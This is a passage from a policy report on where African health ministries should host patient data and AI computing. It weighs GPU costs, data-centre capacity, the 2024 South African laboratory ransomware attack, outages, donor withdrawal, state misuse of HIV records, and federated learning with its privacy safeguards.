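Training a general language model from scratch costs far more. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024. At the prices Rees gives, that much computing would cost about $227 million at the world average and $420 million in Africa, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. Twelve thousand GPUs doing nothing else could finish the training in about three and a half months. They would draw about 15 megawatts before cooling, half of the 30 megawatts that a 2025 industry report, cited by allAfrica, estimates for all of East Africa's data centres.

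Only this kind of work needs a very large data centre, and a health ministry has little reason to do it. Meta lets anyone download its trained Llama models, and other companies release similar open-weight models, which users can run and adjust on their own machines. A ministry that wants an assistant in Kinyarwanda could fine-tune one of these on local text and recordings. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* likewise recommends small language models over training frontier models where resources are scarce.

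Using a finished model can also be cheap. A small X-ray model, for example, runs on a laptop. *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs* (Vota, 2026) reports that webinar speaker Hannah Cooper Klein argued Malawi lacks the computing capacity to run even a perfect AI radiology tool. Such a tool could do a lot of good there, since Malawi has about one radiologist for every 8.8 million people. But Klein's warning applies better to large language models that thousands of health workers consult all day, because a ministry would have to pay for GPUs for as long as the models were in use.

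### How much capacity Africa has

Recent estimates differ, but they put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 1% or less. Capacity here means the electricity that a centre can supply to its computers. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, counts 360 megawatts in operation, 238 under construction and 656 planned, and puts the share at 0.6%. The article also gives a world total of 5.5 gigawatts, which must be wrong or count something narrower, because 360 megawatts would be 6.5% of it.

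Obinna Isiadinso of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm, gives a higher figure of about 500 megawatts, or 1%, in The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*. But 500 megawatts is only 0.4% of the newspaper's own world total of 122 gigawatts. Claims of nearly 2% may come from counting buildings. Forus, an international network of non-profit groups, counts 223 African facilities among more than 11,800 worldwide, which is 1.9% (Forus itself prints less than 0.02%). African data centres tend to be small, so counting buildings makes the continent's share of capacity look larger than it is.

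*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) uses an industry directory that lists about 256 data centres, more than half of them in five countries: South Africa (64), Nigeria (28), Kenya (19), Morocco (14) and Egypt (13). Rwanda has three, according to allAfrica. Teraco, a South African data-centre company, reports that only 21 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have a carrier-neutral data centre, where customers can choose between network companies, and that six of those countries have only one operator. A ministry in one of those six would have trouble moving its servers to a competitor without sending them abroad.

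GPUs are scarcer still, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the African technology company Cassava Technologies, told ITWeb he had heard that only 80 Nvidia GPUs were available on the continent before he ordered 12,000. He was promoting his own purchase, and the number may leave out GPUs that universities had bought.

Estimates of how much African data is stored abroad are also weak. Tech Africa News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) credits IFC and GSMA, an association of mobile phone companies, with an estimate of more than 80%, but Forus credits them only with the claim that most African data is stored abroad.

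In *Beyond the Homepage*, Thodi loaded popular websites from inside 12 countries and recorded where each part of a page came from, weighted by size. Domestic servers supplied 66% of the content in South Africa, 15% in Egypt, 13% in Algeria, 10% in Tanzania and 3% in Malawi. But Malawi got another 62% from elsewhere in the region, mainly South Africa, and Tanzania got another 44% from its region.

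Internet traffic is a poor guide to where organisations store their files. Up to 70% of Nigeria's internet traffic now stays in the country, according to Nairametrics (2026), mostly because social media and other foreign platforms have put servers there. Yet about 80% of websites with Nigeria's .ng addresses are hosted abroad. Neither figure measures how many patients' health records are stored outside the country.

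### Cassava and Nvidia

Cassava's project is the largest attempt so far to bring GPUs to Africa. In March 2025 the company said it would have its first cluster running in South Africa by June, followed by others in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025).

Accounts of its size and cost differ. Masiyiwa said 12,000 GPUs for all five countries had reached Cape Town and workers were installing them nearby. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $700m AI data centre rollout* reports that Cassava received 3,000 GPUs in South Africa and would install 12,000 more in the other four countries over three to four years. It calls the project a $700 million deal, but the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* says Cassava "aims to raise" that sum.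 For 15,000 GPUs, $700 million would be about $47,000 each, which is plausible if it includes buildings and power equipment.

By March 2026, only the South African site had reached installation. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* says the company was deploying GPUs there and still planned to expand to the other four countries. TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour* describes the South African site as deployed and already offering several AI models to customers. A hospital in Nairobi wanting to use Cassava's GPUs may therefore have to send its X-rays to Cape Town, and Kenya's export rules could treat that no more favourably than sending them to Ireland.

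Most of the funding is private, and Cassava's shareholders include Google and Nvidia. If the GPUs stand idle, the investors take the first losses, which is a big advantage for African health ministries over building the same infrastructure themselves.

### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

Kenya's best-known project shows how a private data centre can become a public expense. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, where Kenya generates geothermal power. It was to sell Microsoft's cloud services to governments and businesses from May 2026, but the developers had not started construction by September 2025, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

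Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying that Kenya would have to cut off half its power to switch on the data centre. That is an exaggeration even for the finished project. The companies planned to start with about 100 megawatts and eventually reach one gigawatt, according to Catenaa. Kenya has about 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity and uses about 2,400 at its peak, so the opening phase would have taken about 3% of capacity and the full gigawatt about a third.

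The more immediate obstacle was who would pay for unused capacity. The companies asked Kenya's government to commit to buying a set amount of computing capacity each year, and the talks broke down when it could not promise as much as they wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, told allAfrica that G42's terms would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment. Kenya's Treasury had also withheld approval for the funding. It was probably right to, because if the government had bought more computing than its agencies could use, it would have had the same problem as the hospital with an idle GPU server, on a much larger scale.

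John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's information ministry, said in May 2026 that the project remained active, according to Quartz (2026), and the companies were still discussing a 60-megawatt version with a local developer. But in August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended, and in September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled" African project.

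Other companies have kept going with different designs. Airtel Africa's data-centre business began building a 44-megawatt centre near Nairobi in September 2025, and Oracle has opened a public cloud in Kenya. Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, reports that in August 2026 Amaco, a Greek energy company, proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would generate its own electricity. Kenya's health ministry can therefore get local hosting without the Olkaria project, though foreign ownership leaves it unclear who controls the machines.

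### Centres that governments build or finance

Several governments have started their own data centres. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* lists major projects in Benin, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Togo. In 2019 Kenya announced that the Chinese company Huawei would build a national data centre and "smart city" systems at Konza, south of Nairobi, with Chinese finance. The price of 17.5 billion shillings (about $173 million at the time) covered both, so it doesn't show what the data centre alone cost.

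Figures on how full such centres are seem even harder to find than their prices, so it is difficult to judge whether any of them was a good purchase. Building one doesn't guarantee that other ministries will use it. In 2021, a newspaper reported that 70% of Nigerian government agencies kept their data on clouds based overseas, although the state-owned company Galaxy Backbone already ran a data centre in Abuja. Before paying for more space, a finance ministry should ask how much of the existing space its agencies use, and why the others went elsewhere.

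Foreign governments and development banks also lend to private operators. IFC lent $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres from Ethiopia to Angola, according to Zawya. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that an American government agency put $300 million into Africa Data Centres, which added 31.3 megawatts and about 100 direct jobs. That is nearly $10 million per megawatt and about $3 million per job.

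### Scale, electricity and dollars

Large data centres cost less to run per computer because five engineers can look after ten servers or several hundred, and because large buildings waste less electricity. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* cites International Energy Agency figures showing that the biggest cloud companies use about 1.14 units of electricity for each unit that reaches their computers, while ordinary organisations' data centres use 1.92. A ministry's server room could therefore use about two thirds more electricity than a large cloud company's data centre for the same work.

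Most new data centres in mature markets are larger than 50 megawatts, while African ones are generally smaller, according to a McKinsey report described in allAfrica's *Africa's Data Centre Market Can Generate $30bn Revenue By 2030*. A bigger centre helps only if customers fill it. According to *Africa Data Centre Market 2026*, new African centres fill slowly and have high energy costs, so many operators now build in stages.

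Power cuts raise costs further. Agbeyangi and Lukose describe daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa, so a data centre there needs batteries and diesel generators that one in Sweden would rarely use. National grids are also small. A 100-megawatt AI centre would need a quarter of the roughly 406 megawatts that Rwanda can generate. On the other hand, much of Kenya's electricity comes from underground heat, and running 1,024 GPUs there would emit about a seventh as much carbon dioxide as in Bangladesh. Little of this matters for a health database that fits in one rack, except the cost of the generator.

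Foreign cloud providers usually bill in dollars. A cloud engineer writing in Minds Africa's *Beyond the API Call* complains that businesses in Lagos, Kigali and Nairobi pay in dollars for GPUs thousands of miles away. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, the Nigerian naira fell from about 460 to the dollar to about 1,500. A steady $10,000 cloud bill would have risen from 4.6 million naira to 15 million for a hospital whose income from patients and the state was still in naira.

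Owning the equipment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the example above, $105,000 of the $145,000 annual cost goes on the server, its power equipment and repairs, most of which the hospital would import. The hospital would pay most of that at once, so a later fall in the currency would affect it less until the server needed replacing. Agbeyangi and Lukose add that tariffs on imported equipment push up the price of digital services. Governments that want local data centres could change those tariffs. According to Teraco, some smaller cloud companies now bill in local currency and charge nothing for moving data out. A hospital may do better to use one of these companies than to buy a server.

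### One for each country, or a few to share

Institutions can avoid paying for idle machines by sharing them. If six hospitals or universities each needed a GPU server for ten days a year, their combined 60 days of use would exceed the 58 days at which owning becomes cheaper than renting in Africa. Any one of them buying a server alone would waste most of the money. Countries could also benefit from sharing, since Malawi's researchers, for example, are unlikely to keep a large cluster busy all year.

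Vota reports Klein's view that separate national build-outs are unrealistic in the near term. She proposes regional computing centres for public purposes such as testing medical models and adapting them to local languages. She also wants governments to negotiate with cloud companies together, because a small country has almost no bargaining power alone but might have some in a group of 20. A panel in Morocco discussed the choice between national and shared infrastructure in April 2026, as TechCabal reported in *Africa can't build 54 clouds, and importing one won't fix it* (2026). Africa CDC has proposed a data centre that could be a shared facility for health.

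National limits on sending records abroad, such as Rwanda's and Kenya's, seriously hinder sharing. Bômont and Marangio (2026) warn in *Africa's Digital Edge* that overly strict localisation rules could split African markets, but also consider local storage crucial to digital sovereignty. Their institute belongs to the European Union, which hopes to sell its data-centre expertise and investment to Africa, so they have some interest in a large and open market.

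A regional centre would also be in another country for most of its members. It could suspend a member that didn't pay, as Akamai suspended Ghana, and a war or trade dispute could cut the connection. South Africa, the obvious host, has had years of scheduled power cuts. Doctors can't do without a live record system for even a day, so these risks are a good reason to keep at least a working copy at home. The risks matter much less for fine-tuning, because a researcher can wait a week or rent GPUs elsewhere. Countries could reasonably keep their record systems at home and share GPUs.

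### What else the money could buy

The hospital's GPU server would cost $145,000 a year even if nobody used it. That would pay for 18,000 rapid laboratory tests for tuberculosis at about $8 each. The tests would help patients immediately and produce the reliable labels that an X-ray model needs. A hospital with thousands of unlabelled images would probably get a better model by spending the money on tests and renting the GPUs.

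The Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, warns that data centres will draw money and political attention away from health care and other basic services. It adds that they create few permanent jobs and that servers, unlike roads or power stations, need replacing every few years. This objection is strongest when the government pays or guarantees the payments. If Cassava's shareholders buy GPUs, the purchase takes nothing from public services unless the state gives up taxes or electricity to attract the investment.

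Supporters can reply that demand often follows supply. GPUs cost more to rent in Africa partly because they are scarce there, so new centres should lower the price for every hospital and university. Bômont and Marangio expect more local capacity to keep economic value on the continent and strengthen technical skills. Those skills also give a ministry more control, because without them it can't easily change hosts during an outage like Ghana's.

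But people learn those skills by running systems and training models, which they can do on gaming computers. A health ministry could pay for several of these computers, a well-run server for each research institute that already has good data, and the engineers' salaries for less than the interest on a loan for a large data centre. At 5%, a $173 million loan would cost about $8.7 million a year in interest, as much as running 60 of the hospital's GPU servers.

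## Attacks, outages and misuse by the state

South Africa's public laboratories store patients' test results within the country, on servers run by a state body. In June 2024 a criminal gang's attack left doctors unable to access those results for about six weeks, and in March 2026 a power fault at the head office in Johannesburg cut off access again. The seventh premise, that data are at least as safe at home as abroad, is therefore false as a general rule. Domestic storage helps when undersea cables break or a foreign company suspends its service, but it does little against hackers and can make it easier for a government to obtain records that could be used to imprison patients.

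### Three hosts and four threats

A health ministry can usually keep its data in a server room in its own building, in rented space at a domestic commercial data centre, or in a foreign cloud. With any of these, an outsider may break in, a fault may stop the service, a foreign company or donor may withdraw, or someone authorised to see the records may use them against patients.

| Threat | Ministry server room | Commercial data centre at home | Foreign cloud |
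|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | High risk if the ministry has few security staff | Good locks and guards, but the ministry's staff usually still install updates | The company updates its own machines, but stolen passwords still work |
| Loss of service | Often one building with one power supply | Generators and several network lines | Many sites, but often at the far end of an undersea cable |
| Foreign withdrawal | Low risk for the machines, higher if donors pay the staff | Depends on who owns the centre | The company can suspend the account |
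| Misuse by the state | No protection | Almost none | Almost none, because the ministry is the customer |

The table shows typical cases, so a ministry with excellent engineers could do better than the first column, and a cloud customer that is careless with passwords could do much worse than the last.

### The attack on South Africa's laboratories

The National Health Laboratory Service (NHLS) does the laboratory tests for more than 80% of South Africans, about 400,000 tests a day. On 21 June 2024, one of its employees clicked a link in a fraudulent email, according to *Cyber hack attack* (Ellis, 2025). This let in BlackSuit, a ransomware gang. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The main attack began at about 3 a.m. the next day, a Saturday. The gang also deleted large parts of the system, including backup servers, according to The Record's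 *South Africa national lab says ransomware recovery to last until mid-July*.

The laboratories could still test blood, but TrakCare, the program that delivers results to doctors, had stopped working. Staff phoned urgent results to the wards and printed the rest. Some set up WhatsApp groups, or wrote results on their hands and ran upstairs with them. Most tests took about twice as long as usual. A hospital blood count, which should take under two hours, took four. Researchers also lost access to decades of results, the kind of archive that could be used to train a model.

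A newspaper put the backlog at more than 6.3 million blood tests. That is about 16 days of normal work, so the estimate may include every test due since the attack, even those staff did by hand. Nobody seems to have counted the patients harmed. Koleka Mlisana, the chief executive, said soon after the attack that she knew of no deaths. Ntobeko Ntusi, the head of the South African Medical Research Council, later said in Daily Maverick's *National Health Laboratory Service system out of action* that "quite a lot of patients died", but gave no number.

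It is also unclear what the gang stole. According to Comparitech, BlackSuit said it had 1.2 terabytes of data, some of it medical, and threatened to publish it unless the NHLS made contact within 72 hours. The NHLS refused to pay. It is uncertain whether the gang carried out its threat.

The NHLS's statements were too hopeful. Within days of the attack it told Daily Maverick (2024) that the TrakCare database and the archive of old results seemed to be unaffected, but in October the health minister said that technicians were still decrypting historical data. Sylvia Sathekge, who now runs the service's IT, says in *CIO Dr Sylvia Sathekge leads cyber recovery and digital renewal* (CIO South Africa) that "patient data integrity remained uncompromised". Strictly, this means that nobody altered the data, which does not rule out that someone copied it.

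Some evidence suggests that patients' identities remained private. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that the NHLS kept patients' details on a separate server from their test results, and that each test apparently carried a number that the system later linked to a patient. A thief who took only the test results might not have known whose they were.

The systems stayed down for about 40 days. Operations were back to normal by 22 August, according to the Department of Health's *Deputy Minister Phaahla welcomes NHLS efforts to restore operations after cyber-attack* (2024). But Mlisana told Parliament in March 2025 that the number of tests had only just returned to its old level. The service missed a quarter of its annual targets, according to MedicalBrief's *NHLS targets dented by 2024 cyber attack*, and committed about 300 million rand (US$16 million) to new equipment and security.

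The gang didn't need unusual skill. NHLS managers told Parliament that their systems were too old to take security updates, that staff knew too little about fraudulent emails, and that even the executives lacked IT skills. The service introduced two-step login (a second proof of identity after the password) only after the attack. The gang could evidently reach the backup servers through the network it controlled. A weekly copy on disks kept unplugged between backups would have survived, though the service could still have lost up to a week's results.

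Laboratories in richer countries have failed in the same way. In the same month, another gang attacked Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals. The gang published stolen files, and Synnovis did not restore all its services until December 2024, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

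### Breaches at other hosts

Between 17 and 25 October 2025, attackers copied about 4.8 million records from M-Tiba, a Kenyan service that people use to save and pay for health care. They had broken into a device at a health-care provider and stolen a login. M-Tiba's operator, CarePay, noticed on 27 October. The records included diagnoses, test results, photographs and identity numbers, and a sample was soon on the dark web, according to TechCabal's *Breach hit 5 million Kenyans’ health data. M-Tiba detected 10 days later* (2025). Kenya's data regulator said it had learned of the breach from the media. The location of M-Tiba's servers would have made little difference, because the attackers had a working login.

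In October 2026 a hacker called ByteToBreach claimed to have taken 80 million patient records from Ampath, a private South African laboratory group. South Africa has about 63 million people. *Ampath downplays data breach claims* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company thinks the figure counts database entries and has found no evidence that the hacker took test results. Ampath accepts that identity numbers and medical insurance details may have leaked.

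Foreign hosts have had similar failures. Oracle, the American company that has opened a public cloud in Kenya, told American hospitals in 2025 that a hacker had used stolen logins to copy patients' records from old servers in its health business. New York's public hospital group blamed an outside supplier for an intrusion that lasted from November 2025 to February 2026 and affected at least 1.8 million people, according to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen from NYC Health* (2026). In 2024 criminals stole data from many customers' accounts at Snowflake, an American cloud database company, mostly by using previously stolen passwords on accounts without two-step login.

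A handful of breaches can't show which kind of host is safest, because nobody counts the attacks that fail. But stolen logins and careless suppliers are a threat with both domestic and foreign hosts, and a ministry can reduce the risk by requiring two-step login wherever its data are stored.

One advantage of large cloud companies is that they update their machines and monitor their networks day and night. The NHLS set aside 15 million rand over three years for security monitoring, or roughly US$270,000 a year. It has some 16,000 users, so a smaller organisation would pay less, but monitoring could still easily cost more than storage. A hospital can keep a million X-rays for about $10,000 a year with a fifth of one engineer's time, but that engineer probably won't be monitoring the system at night or on weekends. A ministry comparing its own server room with a cloud bill should include the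 cost of round-the-clock monitoring.

### Broken cables and shared power lines

On 14 March 2024, four undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire broke, probably because of an underwater landslide. About a dozen countries, including Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria, lost some or most of their internet connectivity, and Côte d'Ivoire's fell to a few per cent of normal. Ghana's communications regulator expected repairs to take at least five weeks. Microsoft's cloud customers in Africa also had trouble, partly because cable breaks in the Red Sea a few weeks earlier had reduced spare capacity on the other side of the continent. Reports focused on banks and phone companies, so it is unclear how many clinics lost access to their records.

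An outage like this is a good reason to keep a working copy of health records in the country. A hospital in Accra that stores its records in Frankfurt needs an undersea cable to open them. If it stores them in Accra, it needs only a domestic line, and if it stores them on a server in the hospital, it needs no outside line. The software must also be able to run without a connection abroad. If it checks each doctor's password with a computer in Ireland, an outage may lock the hospital out of its own server.

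A ministry can also protect itself by using two sites. Engineers describe reliability by availability, the share of the time that a system works:

One site at 99%: 1% × 365 days = 3.65 days down a year

Two independent sites at 99%: 1% × 1% × 525,600 minutes = about 53 minutes down a year

Multiplying the two sites' downtime percentages gives the share of the year when both are down only if the sites fail independently. Suppose that each site is down for 1% of the year, and that a fifth of that downtime comes from a power line or cable they share. Both sites then go down together for 0.2% of the year, or 17.5 hours. Overlapping but unrelated faults add about half an hour. The hospital therefore loses access to its records for about 18 hours a year, roughly 20 times the 0.9 hours obtained by multiplying the percentages.

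The four West African cables crossed the same stretch of seabed, so they were not independent backups for one another. Data centres have the same problem if they depend on the same electrical substation. MedicalBrief's *Lights back on at Johannesburg hospitals after two-day outage* describes how a burnt part at one substation cut the power to several medical facilities. Two data centres fed by that substation would both have needed their generators for the same two days.

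In March 2026, unreliable power around the NHLS head office stopped TrakCare at about nine o'clock on a Monday evening, and public hospitals throughout the country could not look up results. A doctor in Cape Town, more than 1,200 kilometres away, still could not get them almost 24 hours later. Ntusi said the service seemed to have no battery supply or other backup for the servers. This was 21 months after the ransomware attack, so the money spent on security had evidently not removed this weakness. Parliament's health committee called in the NHLS to explain how it would prevent another failure (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

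Commercial data centres also fail. Pennington (2026), in *Southern hospital IT outage caused by third-party hardware failure, Health NZ says*, reports that New Zealand's health service blamed one for an outage in Auckland and Northland in January 2026. Earlier that month, a supplier's hardware broke down and hospitals in the south of the country used paper for 36 hours. eHealthNews.nz describes a New Zealand outage in which both the main and standby equipment failed. The servers were running, but nobody could reach them.

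Two sites that share passwords can fail together, just as two sites that share a power supply can. An intruder who steals an administrator login that opens both sites can erase the data at both in one night.

### When American money stopped

A supplier of any nationality can cut off service. Akamai suspended Ghana's reporting servers over a bill, and Ghana's health minister accused a Ghanaian company of shutting down hospital records. The largest recent withdrawal was of American foreign aid, which the Trump administration froze in January 2025. By July the administration had closed USAID.

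USAID had been the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys for four decades. Interviewers visited thousands of households in each of about 90 countries to ask about births, deaths, vaccines and illness, and in many places they also tested blood for HIV or anaemia. The American government ended its support in February 2025. Work on new surveys stopped, and the programme stopped answering requests for data from earlier ones. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of the interrupted surveys.

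This matters for medical AI because household surveys reach people who never visit a clinic. They can show whether a hospital's records leave out the rural poor. Clinics also need to know how common a disease is to set an AI tool's threshold, and the surveys provide some of those figures.

The American HIV programme, PEPFAR, had its own central reporting system, built with the same DHIS2 software that many ministries use. In January 2025 The New York Times reported that officials had been told PEPFAR's data systems would close that evening. The US government could close its own DHIS2 system, but not one that a ministry ran itself. In this case local control protected data, as long as someone kept paying for the servers and staff.

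Evidence on individual countries is patchy. Reuters reported in May 2025 that viral load tests, which show whether HIV treatment is working, had fallen by up to 21% in some groups of patients in South Africa. The figures came from the NHLS, so a domestic, state-owned database helped people measure the damage. Ethiopia's health ministry ended the contracts of about 5,000 health workers funded by American grants. In Kenya, about 74% of research funding comes from abroad, according to Omelo's *Inside the fight to reclaim Africa's data and knowledge*.

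A national data centre would have prevented few of these losses, because interviewers would still need wages and vehicles, and clinics would still need clerks to enter patients' visits. A government that fears losing its data when a donor leaves should first move the interviewers and clerks onto its own payroll.

### Lists of people with HIV

In February 2015 Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, told local officials to compile data on schoolchildren with HIV and their guardians, and on pregnant and breastfeeding women with the virus. KELIN, a Kenyan legal group that works on HIV, challenged the order. In December 2016 the High Court ruled that the order violated the right to privacy and the children's interests. The court told the government to replace any names it had collected with codes, so that nobody could link a person to an HIV test.

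The government may well have meant to improve treatment, but it could have used totals to plan clinics and order drugs. A list of names is much more dangerous because a clerk could show it to a neighbour. A child could then be bullied at school, and a woman whose husband didn't know her status could be beaten or thrown out of her home.

Other records can put patients and clinicians at risk of prison. In 2019, police in Kilifi County, Kenya, entered a clinic where a clinician had treated a 16-year-old girl for pregnancy complications. They arrested the clinician and the girl over a suspected abortion and took the girl's treatment records. A High Court judge dismissed the charges in 2022.

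More than 30 African countries have laws against gay sex. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes life imprisonment the penalty for gay sex and allows the death penalty for "aggravated homosexuality", which includes repeat offences. It also required people who suspected an offence to tell the police. The Constitutional Court struck down this requirement in April 2024 but left most of the Act in place. A prescription for HIV prevention drugs and a particular set of tests may be enough to reveal a man's sexuality, even if his medical file doesn't mention it.

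The officers in Kilifi had to visit a clinic to get one girl's file. With a national database, an official could find in seconds the name of every woman in the county whom a clinic had treated after a miscarriage. The features that make a database useful for research, such as a single number for each patient and standard codes for each illness, also make this search easy.

None of the three hosts prevents the state from misusing health data. A foreign cloud company will normally let the health ministry see its own data, because the ministry is the customer. Having to deal with a company abroad might delay police who wanted a private hospital's files, but they could instead arrest the hospital's administrator and demand the password. Foreign storage can also expose data to American authorities, who can demand it from American companies under the CLOUD Act, though for most patients the local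 police are a more immediate danger.

### Separate storage, access logs and regulators

Paper files also leak, and a good national database can limit who sees what. The Kenyan court's remedy was a form of separate storage. The medical database holds a random code in place of each name, and a different organisation keeps the list that matches codes to people. An official who searched for women with HIV would find only codes, while researchers could still use the records to train a model. The protection fails if one minister controls both organisations, or if each record still includes a birth date and a village.

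Access logs record who opened each file and when. A program that checked M-Tiba's logs might have detected one provider's account copying records from thousands of hospitals and clinics. Estonia also lets patients see who has looked at their files. Logs are useful only if the system's administrator can't edit them. They deter curious clerks more than officials compiling a list on a minister's orders, who have little reason to fear being recorded.

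That is why the regulator has to be independent of the ministry and have the power to punish it. In July 2023, South Africa's Information Regulator fined the justice department five million rand (about US$270,000) for ignoring an order to renew its security software, according to Daily Maverick. Another attack the next year disrupted the department's child maintenance payments. The regulator has also fined Lancet Laboratories, a private company, for failing to tell patients about a breach in reasonable time, as MedicalBrief reports. In March 2025, nine months after the NHLS attack, the regulator was still deciding whether to open a full investigation.

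Even well-funded regulators can be slow. In June 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its final decision on a ransomware attack at a hospital laboratory, more than seven years after the hospital detected it. That is too slow for a patient whom the police are looking for, who needs a court that can block a search within hours.

The surest protection is to leave the most sensitive facts out of the national database, but this can also harm patients. For example, rifampicin, a standard tuberculosis drug, weakens dolutegravir, a common HIV drug, so patients who take both usually need double the daily dose of dolutegravir. A doctor treating someone with both diseases must therefore be able to see the whole record, although the ministry needs only the number of such patients. A record system can let doctors open one patient's file at a time but block searches for everyone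 in a district who has HIV.

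## Ways to use data without choosing between a national data centre and a foreign cloud

Research centres in eight African countries have trained a tuberculosis model together without sending their chest X-rays to one another. They used federated learning, one of several ways to use health data without building a national data centre or sending records to a foreign cloud. A country can also let researchers analyse records inside a secure system, share a data centre with its neighbours, or run a downloaded AI model on its own machines.

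| Arrangement | What stays at home | What leaves | Whom the country must trust | Equipment and skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Each hospital's records | Model updates and the finished model | Whoever runs the coordinating server, and the other hospitals | A computer at every site and someone who can keep it connected |
| Trusted research environment | All the records | Results that a checker has approved | The institution that runs it | One secure server, and staff to vet researchers and results |
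| Shared data centre at Africa CDC | Any copies the country keeps | Whatever the country sends | Africa CDC and its suppliers | A good connection at home and a large centre in Addis Ababa |
| Open-weight model on local machines | Records and questions about patients | Nothing | The model's developer, for quality | Anything from a laptop to a $300,000 server |

### How federated learning works

Suppose hospitals in Accra and Kumasi want to train a tuberculosis model together but won't exchange records. A coordinating server sends both hospitals the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays, which changes the model's parameters, then sends the new parameters to the server. The server averages the two sets and sends the result to both hospitals. They repeat this cycle, called a round, until the model stops improving.

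The usual method, federated averaging, counts each site's parameters in proportion to its records:

w = (n₁ ÷ n) × w₁ + (n₂ ÷ n) × w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the value of a parameter after training at site 1, n₁ is the number of records at that site, and n is the total number of records at all sites. If Accra has 8,000 records and arrives at a value of 0.5, and Kumasi has 2,000 records and arrives at 1.0, the shared value is:

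w = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1.0) = 0.6

A simple average would be 0.75. The server repeats the weighted calculation for every parameter, and an X-ray model may have 25 million of them. The weighting treats all patients equally, but it gives little influence to a small hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere. Such a hospital can fine-tune the finished model on its own records.

Federated learning can perform almost as well as training on pooled data. In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) divided a public collection of brain tumour scans by the ten institutions that had supplied them. Models trained on a single institution's scans averaged a Dice score of 73. Federated learning scored 85.7 and pooled training 86.2, though federated learning needed more than twice as many passes through the data. The ten institutions did not run a live network for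 this test.

Federated learning helps some sites more than others. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a federation of six HIV clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean, with 22,234 patients. For predicting death within a year, the average AUC was 0.747 when each clinic trained its own model, 0.758 with the best federated method and 0.762 with pooled data. Small clinics in Honduras and Mexico gained most. The clinic in Haiti, which had 13,456 of the patients and a quite different epidemic, gained almost nothing.

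This could make African federations hard to set up. A large Nigerian hospital might have the most data and the least reason to join, so its smaller partners may need to offer it something else, such as equipment or help with labelling.

### What a model update can reveal

Keeping records at home doesn't guarantee that they stay private, because an update depends on the records behind it. A simple model shows why. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. When it trains on one patient, the changes are proportional to:

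change in the constant: p − y

change in the weight for age: (p − y) × age

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if she wasn't. Anyone who sees both changes can find the patient's age by dividing the change in the weight for age by the change in the constant. If the constant changed by 0.02 and the weight for age by 0.62, the patient is 31. Dividing the changes in the other weights by the change in the constant reveals every other fact the hospital entered about her.

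An update based on thousands of patients reveals much less about each of them. But researchers have reconstructed images from the updates of larger models, especially when few images went into each update. The finished model can also leak information about patients. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so an attacker who already has a man's test results may be able to work out whether he was in the training data. If everyone in the training data had HIV, the attacker would then know that he has it.

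Hospitals can reduce these risks with secure aggregation, in which each hospital adds random numbers to its update. These numbers cancel out in the total, so the server can compute the average but not recover what any one hospital sent. Differential privacy adds noise that doesn't cancel out, which protects patients better but makes the model less accurate. Some kinds of encryption let the server average updates that it can't decrypt, but this is slow for large models. *Equitable Federated Learning with NCA* (2025) proposes a model small enough to train on a smartphone and to encrypt in this way.

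However, hiding individual updates from the server makes it hard to find out which hospital sent a bad one. A careless or hacked hospital can spoil the shared model with such updates, a risk that *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* calls data poisoning.

### The Ghana malaria study

Many health facilities in Ghana refuse to transfer patient records even when the law allows it, according to Kovor and Osei (2026), in *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction*. They tested whether federated learning could get around this. They divided national survey data on 10,287 children aged six months to nearly five years, who had all taken a rapid malaria test, among five simulated regional sites. They ran all five sites and the server on an ordinary computer with no GPU. The model had only 13 parameters, so in a real deployment an update would fit in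 a text message.

Kovor and Osei measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.25 because a quarter of the children had malaria. The model trained on the pooled data scored 0.8854.

| How the children were divided | Federated averaging | FedProx |
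|---|---|---|
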